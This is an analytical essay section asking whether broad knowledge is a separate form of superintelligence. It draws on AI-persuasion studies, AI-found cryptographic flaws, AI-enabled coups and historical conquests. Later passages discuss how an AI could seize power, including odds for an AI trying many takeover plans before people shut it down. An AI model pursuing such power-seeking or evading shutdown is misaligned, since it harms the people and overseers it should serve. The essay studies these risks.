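Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count both kinds of intelligence. They score AI systems on ten abilities worth ten points each, based on a later version of Cattell's theory. GPT-4 got 8 for general knowledge and 0 for reasoning about new problems, while GPT-5 got 9 and 7. Reasoning therefore improved enormously while the score for knowledge hardly moved, which suggests that the two can come apart. (GPT-4 was already close to the maximum for knowledge, so the scores could have hidden a large gain.)

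### A mass of detail

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, takes nearly the opposite view from Chollet. He wrote in 2011 that future superintelligences will get their broad abilities mainly from "vast mental content" and computing power, and that clever overall designs will add little. He compares a mind to a city like New York, which works well because people got an enormous number of details right over a long time. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a vastly better city overnight. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a later version in which Hanson also compares brains to ecosystems and economies.

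Hanson relied partly on the experience of Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who concluded from one of his early programs that the main obstacle was how little knowledge it had. Lenat thought that the more knowledge a program has, the faster it can learn. He went on to lead Cyc, a huge effort to give a computer common sense by entering facts as formal statements.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He argued that replacing all its English words with random codes would make it obvious that it contained only suggestive labels and no knowledge of the real world. Hanson replied that the same treatment would leave a person unable to hold a conversation.

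Language models partly support both men's views. They gained a wide range of abilities by absorbing a huge amount of content, without anyone first finding a theory of intelligence, which is roughly what Hanson would have expected. But the content became useful when networks learned it themselves, and today's models weren't developed from Cyc. Li's finding that small models have become better at reasoning without storing more facts also counts against the idea that reasoning depends mostly on content. It isn't decisive, because Hanson's "content" includes methods and tricks as well as facts.

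If Hanson is mostly right, much of what looks like quality would be accumulated knowledge, and breadth wouldn't be a kind of quality.

### Two systems that differ only in knowledge

One way to test whether breadth is a separate advantage is to hold speed, number of copies and reasoning skill fixed and vary only what a system knows. Suppose two hypothetical systems, Wide and Narrow, run at the same speed, have one copy each, and do equally well on puzzles that need no outside facts. Narrow has learned everything in print about musical instruments, while Wide has learned everything in print about every subject.

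A church restores its organ, and a few years later the lead pipes start to crumble. Narrow suggests damp, a bad alloy or careless cleaning as the cause. Wide also knows that museums avoid keeping lead objects in oak cabinets, because oak gives off acetic acid vapour, which corrodes lead. The restorers replaced some of the organ's woodwork with new oak, so Wide suggests testing the air around it. The two systems would do equally well on a chess problem or a question about tuning a pipe, and Wide's advantage here comes entirely from knowing how oak affects lead.

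None of Bostrom's forms would give Narrow the knowledge it lacks without an experiment. If Narrow ran 10,000 times as fast, it could think of many more explanations, but it couldn't work out what oak gives off just by thinking about organs. It could design an experiment that seals strips of lead in jars, each with a different material from the organ, but running faster wouldn't make the lead corrode sooner. A thousand copies of Narrow would have the same gap in their knowledge. A cleverer Narrow might choose a better experiment, but it would still have to wait for the result.

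With a library, though, Narrow could read a thousand books in 80 minutes at 10,000 times human speed, and one of them would probably mention oak. A thousand copies could split the books between them, and a cleverer system would need fewer books. So any of the three forms can replace breadth if someone has already written down the answer and the system has access to it.

Dendral, an old program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, gives an idea of how much computing power knowledge can replace. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes a typical problem in which Dendral started with 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14.7 million. Rules of thumb for interpreting mass spectrometry data left 1.3 million, and basic chemistry left 1.07 million. Rules for interpreting nuclear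 magnetic resonance data then left one.

Lenat and Feigenbaum remark that a computer with 43 million processors could have sped up a blind search as much as Dendral's knowledge of chemistry did. On the measure that Gowers proposed for mathematical proofs, that knowledge was worth about 25 bits of hints. The comparison slightly overstates the value of knowledge, because the final step also used new data. It also overstates the value of brute force, because a program that tries all 43 million structures still needs chemistry to recognise the right one.

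A weakness of the test is that reasoning skill is hard to hold fixed. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge. If Wide has studied statistics, it will probably interpret the church's humidity readings better than Narrow does. To make the comparison fair, you would have to teach Narrow statistics, then perhaps experimental design, and soon Narrow would have broad knowledge too.

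Wide's success in the test shows that knowledge is a separate factor, but not that it is a fourth form of superintelligence. Two systems that differed only in how much money they had would also perform differently, and nobody thinks money is a form of superintelligence. Knowledge could still belong on Bostrom's list of ten advantages rather than among his three forms.

### Each form can produce the others

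Bostrom distinguishes a superintelligence's direct reach, the tasks it is already suited to, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after creating other kinds of superintelligence. He thinks the three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. For example, a fast mind could spend a subjective century designing a cleverer one.

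Breadth fits this pattern fairly well. A fast mind could acquire it by reading, and a clever one could acquire it too. In the scenario that Hanson attributes to Yudkowsky, for example, an AI starts out knowing almost nothing and within weeks knows more than the rest of the world put together. Conversely, a system that knew chip design, neuroscience and programming could help build a faster or cleverer successor. But human researchers already have all that knowledge between them, so breadth alone might not produce such a successor much sooner than they would.

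Bostrom lists speed and quality separately even though speed can produce quality, so it would be inconsistent to exclude breadth merely because speed can produce it too. But producing breadth takes time, sometimes more than a fast thinker would like. If nobody has published the answer, reading can't remove the limit set by the lead strips in the jars.

### Can breadth stand in for learning?

Newman asks whether models' superhuman breadth could make up for how inefficiently they learn. A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have driven for millions. In August 2025 he suspected that models' huge store of crystallised knowledge hid a weakness in fluid intelligence. On very hard mathematics problems, models tended to recall an obscure theorem or grind out a long answer, and rarely found an elegant solution. The weakness has clearly shrunk since then,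 given that Maynard saw a real new idea in Claude's work on the zeta function.

Breadth may partly replace learning. Lenat and Feigenbaum's "breadth hypothesis" is that a problem solver who lacks specific knowledge often has to use more general knowledge or an analogy with a distant subject. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit might think of water pipes and look for the equivalent of a leak. Someone who knows more subjects will more often find a close analogy, and then has less to learn from scratch. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had much less evidence for the breadth hypothesis than for the value of specialist knowledge.

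Broad knowledge substitutes best for learning on the job at the beginning. Suppose a model can handle 80 per cent of the problems in an office job on its first day, because they resemble problems it has read about. A new employee handles 50 per cent, but gains ten points a month as she learns how the office works, so she catches up after three months. The model's remaining problems depend on things like which supplier always delivers late, and knowing more chemistry or history won't help with those. As Newman says, current models do every task as if they were in their first hour on the job.

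Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new long-term memories. An agent can keep notes and read them later, which helps, but it has to work out what is worth writing down. Breadth may be an excellent substitute for fast learning in a task that takes an afternoon, but it is a much poorer one in a job that takes a year.

### A distinct advantage, but probably not a fourth form

The best argument for a fourth category is that breadth can be superhuman when nothing else is, so a classification that leaves it out seems incomplete. A single copy of a model, running at human speed and reasoning as well as an average graduate, would still know about more subjects than anyone alive. It could notice the oak when a room full of organ builders had missed it. Language models did in fact acquire wide knowledge well before strong reasoning. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes current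 systems as already superhuman at reading and recalling information, citing the fact that they know more languages than any person.

The best argument against counting breadth as a fourth form is that Bostrom requires a superintelligence to greatly outperform the best human minds, and breadth alone would only make a system equal to the experts in each field. Someone who had mastered every university subject would outperform the chemists at law, but not at chemistry. She would outperform all the experts only on problems that span several fields, and a well-run team with a good library could eventually solve many of those too.

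The argument against counting breadth as a fourth form is stronger if the question is about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Breadth then belongs with his ten advantages, because it makes each of the three forms more powerful. It is still a superhuman advantage, and neither speed, numbers nor quality of thought fully accounts for it.

In measuring AI, Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test for what a well-educated adult knows, not the combined knowledge of all such adults. A model that has mastered a thousand specialties therefore gets the same ten points for knowledge as one with a good general education. That is sensible for deciding whether an AI has reached human level, but anyone who used the total score to judge a system's capability would miss most of its breadth.

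Whether breadth is a separate advantage also affects what developers can do about dangerous knowledge. If breadth is separate from reasoning, developers can leave a subject such as virology out of the training data and still get a model that thinks well. If knowledge is a large part of quality, as Hanson's view implies, every omission makes the model a little worse at thinking in general. The example of the organ suggests that one missing subject does little harm elsewhere. It also suggests that omitting a subject won't be enough, because a fast or clever system with a library can learn it anyway, so developers would also have to control what the system can read.

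## How much strategic power could breadth confer?

Suppose a president who has lost an election wants to stay in office. He needs lawyers to find a pretext in the emergency laws, engineers to shut down parts of the telephone network, accountants to keep paying the army after parliament cuts off the money, and speechwriters to justify it on television. Any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. If he has to approach 20 experts and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing him, the plan stays secret about 36 per cent of the time. If a language model can do most of this work and he approaches only three people, it stays secret about 86 per cent of the time.

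Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, which has given those others a chance to stop them. AI that could do the jobs of those others would remove that chance. Davidson and his colleagues single out three risks. The head of a government or company could have AI workers that are personally loyal to him, regardless of the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army later adopts. And a few people, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

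Breadth mainly reduces the president's need for experts, just as a broad model might let the hospital with the flooded mine hire two specialists instead of eight. It reduces his need for soldiers much less, because he relies on their numbers and weapons. The leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the parliament building. Better legal or technical advice would hardly have changed the soldiers' minds. Loyal military robots could have replaced them, but building robots would take factories as well as knowledge.

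The president also has to trust his model. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power with AI instead of people can't easily use people to control the AI. If the AI has aims of its own, he may have done the hard part of a takeover for it. An AI acting for itself could also use its breadth to rely on fewer human helpers. It would still need somebody to do physical work, and in the 2025 laboratory trial, advice from a model did not significantly improve novices' overall success.

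### Winning arguments with facts

Another way to get people's cooperation is to persuade them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how well language models do this. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, in conversations across 707 political issues that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that did not talk to a model.

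Each model received one of eight strategies at random. The models moved opinions by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points, or 27 per cent more, when told to supply facts and evidence. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values did less well, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

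The more persuasive models were less accurate. Across all models, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but telling the most persuasive version of GPT-4o tested to use facts lowered its share from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. Such conversations contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30 per cent were wrong. That is six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive. Perhaps models that have to keep producing facts run out of ones they can recall reliably.

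Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested models against people, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the ten issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made a model write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

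Most of the models' lead therefore seems to come from speed. The debaters knew their ten issues well, and at equal speed a model's wider knowledge gave it no measurable advantage. Breadth matters more when nobody knows the subject in advance. At the debaters' rate of about 48 minutes of research per issue, a person would need 14 working weeks to prepare for all 707 issues in the earlier study, whereas the models did no preparation.

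Persuasion may not require much real knowledge. In the 2026 study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which speakers were making things up. In the 2025 study, a model with only 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, which surely knew far more. Another copy of GPT-4o, trained to predict changes of opinion, helped by picking the best of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, but the claims in those drafts, true or false, came from the small model.

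It would be hard to turn these results into political power. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a party held one such conversation with a tenth of all voters, average opinion would differ by about 0.2 points after the same interval. That might matter in a very close election, but the party would have to get millions of people to discuss politics with a chatbot, and its opponents could do the same.

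Models can also get people to act. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and a model raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect. A persuasive model may therefore be more useful for getting someone to quickly transfer money or reveal a password than for winning lasting loyalty.

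### Secrets in the mathematics

Expertise can also produce discoveries that matter to states. Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone knows, would take too long to solve. Anyone who finds a fast way to solve them may be able to read other people's secrets or forge their signatures.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

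More serious findings followed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and kept their methods secret. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, were unaffected.

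Governments evidently care about such knowledge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both companies now intend to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now as they had planned.

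Outsiders can't tell how much breadth contributed, because the companies haven't explained the attacks. One attack might depend on a theorem from a branch of mathematics that few cryptographers study, just as the unit distance result depended on number theory that few geometers knew. But cryptographers have looked for weaknesses for decades, and many know the relevant mathematics well.

Codebreaking also suits a persistent system with narrow knowledge, because success is often easy to recognise and a model can discard bad ideas with little effort, as it can with formal proofs. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check, since nobody can simply run the attack to confirm the claimed speed-up. Given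 what AI systems achieved in mathematics that autumn, depth and computing power probably mattered at least as much as breadth.

If a single government had found the weaknesses and told nobody, it might have read its rivals' messages for years, which would be a huge advantage. But acting on what it read could give the secret away, and knowing an enemy's plans isn't enough to defeat that enemy. The Allies still had to fight the Second World War even though British codebreakers read a great deal of German radio traffic.

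### Explorers who starved and explorers who conquered

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans dominate the planet because of their "collective brains", meaning the know-how that groups build up over generations. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, quotes him as attributing this dominance to our "unique ability to learn from others, not to our raw brainpower". Part of his evidence is that European explorers starved in places where other people had lived for thousands of years. Sir John Franklin and 128 of his men died after Arctic ice trapped their ships in the 1840s.

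Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia in 1861 and ran short of food on the way back. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* describes how they copied the local Yantruwanta people, who made cakes from the seeds of a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills didn't realise that nardoo is poisonous unless you soak it in water, and they slowly died of starvation and a lack of vitamin B1. The Yantruwanta could have warned them, but Burke had rudely refused their gifts of food. John King, the last survivor, found the Yantruwanta and lived with them for months until rescuers arrived.

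These cases support the view that knowledge can matter more than intelligence, and that view favours a system that has learned much of what people have written down. A model could now tell Burke to soak the nardoo, because a library has put the advice on its website. But in 1861 the people who knew this had not published it, and models still lack whatever people today haven't written down. The analogy is also weak in one respect, because an AI system with an internet connection isn't stranded in a desert and can ask someone for information it lacks.

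Henrich's cases also don't show that reasoning is unimportant. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) used a computer game in which people and simple learning programs made virtual tools. Reasoning helped the people innovate, but groups made more complex tools than any isolated individual could in the same time. Large groups whose members were only partly connected did best. If partial connection helps by preserving a variety of approaches, a million copies of one model may be a worse collective brain than we would expect from their number.

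Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from explorers who succeeded. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and very little information about the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Two years later he ruled its capital. Francisco Pizarro set out against the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men, although some of his enemies had more cannons.

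Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain all this. He thinks 500 local warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. He suggests that the Europeans had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy because they had made similar conquests before. Pizarro, for example, could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for a century. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might be able to take over with only a modest lead in technology and cunning, even if it started out knowing little about the world.

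Disease is the most obvious objection. Smallpox killed many people on all sides during Cortés's war, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, but he wanted only ports, which are much easier to hold than an empire.

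Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures compared with their successes, but at least one expedition failed badly. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons and horses. Only four of them reached Mexico.

Allies explain much of the difference between Cortés and Burke. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. His general experience helped him recruit them, and they had the local knowledge he lacked. A broad AI system could also get missing facts from people, if some of them wanted to help. But the rivals of a company with a leading AI model may be able to rent a similar one the same day, whereas the Aztecs had no horses or steel and no way to acquire a century of European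 experience in two years.

### Why aren't physicists in charge?

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects to the idea that a very intelligent AI would naturally become powerful. If intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, he says, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people are physicists, who don't run the world. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of his office.

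Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel therefore expects companies staffed by AI to outcompete other companies in the normal way, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone. His argument applies to breadth too. If Trevithick had also mastered patent law and banking, he might have died rich, but the extra knowledge alone wouldn't have given him political power.

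A long reply to Patel on the EA Forum makes one of the purest cases for breadth. It argues that people's abilities are uneven. A brilliant physicist may be an idiot about politics, and a politician may have no idea what physics could do with the labour he controls. An AI could combine both kinds of understanding and have thousands of copies working towards the same goals. This seems right about planning, and the president with the emergency decree would find such an adviser very useful. The argument is less convincing about authority, because people won't obey an AI just because it understands why they obey a president.

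The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. They compare strategy to weather forecasting. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would add only about 20 days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Barak and Edelman think politics and business are similarly chaotic, so an AI would be far better than a human at engineering but might not be far better at running a company.

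They support this with Swedish army test scores. Male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85 above, and mayors 0.6 above. If strategy rewarded the ability to process information, they would expect leaders to come from the very top of the range.

The scores are weak evidence about breadth, because no Swedish mayor has mastered a thousand specialties. Voters and company boards also choose leaders for other qualities, such as ambition and charm. The forecasting results fit Barak and Edelman's view better, since AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters but haven't far surpassed them. But a strategist doesn't have to predict events far in advance. Cortés succeeded in Mexico by adapting to events, most of which he could not have predicted.

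A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one brilliant strategy that works. Breadth makes this objection stronger, because a system that knows more fields can think of more strategies. Suppose it has 20 independent plans for seizing power, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. If it can try them all, the chance that at least one works is 64 per cent. If people notice the first failure and shut the system down, its chance of success is 5 per cent.

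*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic arguments about AI risk assume an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If it couldn't, deciding whether to try would be much more complicated, because the AI would have to weigh the possible gains against the risk of failure. An AI with 20 poor plans might therefore do better to keep working for people.

### Who else has the model?

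Barak and Edelman's most important point is that an ambitious AI would be up against people who have AI engineers and advisers of their own. It has an enormous lead in breadth over unaided people but little or no lead over people with a similar model, so how much power breadth gives depends mostly on who else has it.

Suppose only the president has a leading model. His decree relies on four obscure laws, and the opposition's lawyers need three weeks to find the flaw in it. By then he has replaced the judges. If he used his lead in AI to gain something lasting, he can keep it even if he loses the lead a few months later. A six-month lead may be long enough to take over the courts but is probably too short to build an army of robots.

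A short lead is more dangerous when defences take a long time to adopt. The post-quantum standards already exist, but Anthropic and OpenAI need months to adopt them, and many organisations will take longer. Someone who found the same weaknesses tomorrow could exploit them in the meantime.

If parliament, the courts and the newspapers have models as good as the president's, somebody finds the flaw in the decree the same afternoon. Most of the advantage from breadth cancels out, and the outcome depends more on the soldiers, money and whom the public believes. More computing power could still help one side by letting it run many more copies, but that advantage would come from numbers rather than breadth.

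Some of the advantage may remain even when the models are equal, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to find them all. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so every side's model might overlook the same flaw. Defenders have advantages too, such as access to their own source code and the legal authority to fix it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an open letter from August that predicted more AI-assisted attacks but also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help repair weaknesses that had built up for years.

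The companies that supply the models would also gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 study that, even if both sides had equal access, suppliers could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. If the president and the opposition both depend on the same three companies, those companies may have more influence than either side wants.

Models that anyone can download remove this dependence. A supplier could no longer cut off the opposition, and a small charity could argue its case with as many facts as a rich one. But suppliers also couldn't block the president's requests, since people can train a downloaded model to stop refusing. Breadth would give hardly anyone a lead over others, although those with more computers could still do more with it.

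Wide access also gives more people dangerous knowledge. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain kind of expertise to kill as many people as possible. If only 1,000 specialists have it, the chance that any of them would is about one in 1,000. If 100 million people have it, about 100 of them would. Most would probably fail for lack of materials or practical skill, but a few successes could be terrible. But killing millions of people would not give an attacker control over the survivors, so this isn't a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

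A company will probably struggle to keep an advantage in breadth for long, because models get most of their breadth from text that any well-funded developer can collect. Having a large model gives some protection, since Li found that small models can't hold as many facts however well developers train them. But a rival can also build a large model, or use retrieval to close some of the gap. The private records that Lee expects companies to guard are easier to keep exclusive, but each company's records cover only its own business.

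Discoveries are easier to monopolise than the general knowledge that may help produce them. As far as is publicly known, only the two companies and the US government have the details of the cryptographic weaknesses. Yet the two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. The companies acknowledge this in their statement, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs."

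### When breadth would be decisive

Breadth could be decisive if a group got it well before its rivals and used the lead to gain something the rivals couldn't take back after catching up. The group would also need a way to act without the consent of many other people. For example, a government might have the only models able to find weaknesses in its rivals' codes, weapons and power grids, and enough loyal robots or soldiers to exploit them all at once. Breadth would help it find weaknesses in several fields and combine them into one plan. It would probably also need depth to find each weakness, and many copies of the models to exploit them before anyone could react.

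In most situations, breadth would be useful but not decisive, because rivals and defenders would have similar models, the most important facts would be secret or local, or the plan would depend on people who could refuse. For example, a president planning a coup who can manage without 17 of his 20 experts is more likely to keep the plan secret until the morning it happens, but he still won't know whether the soldiers will obey him.
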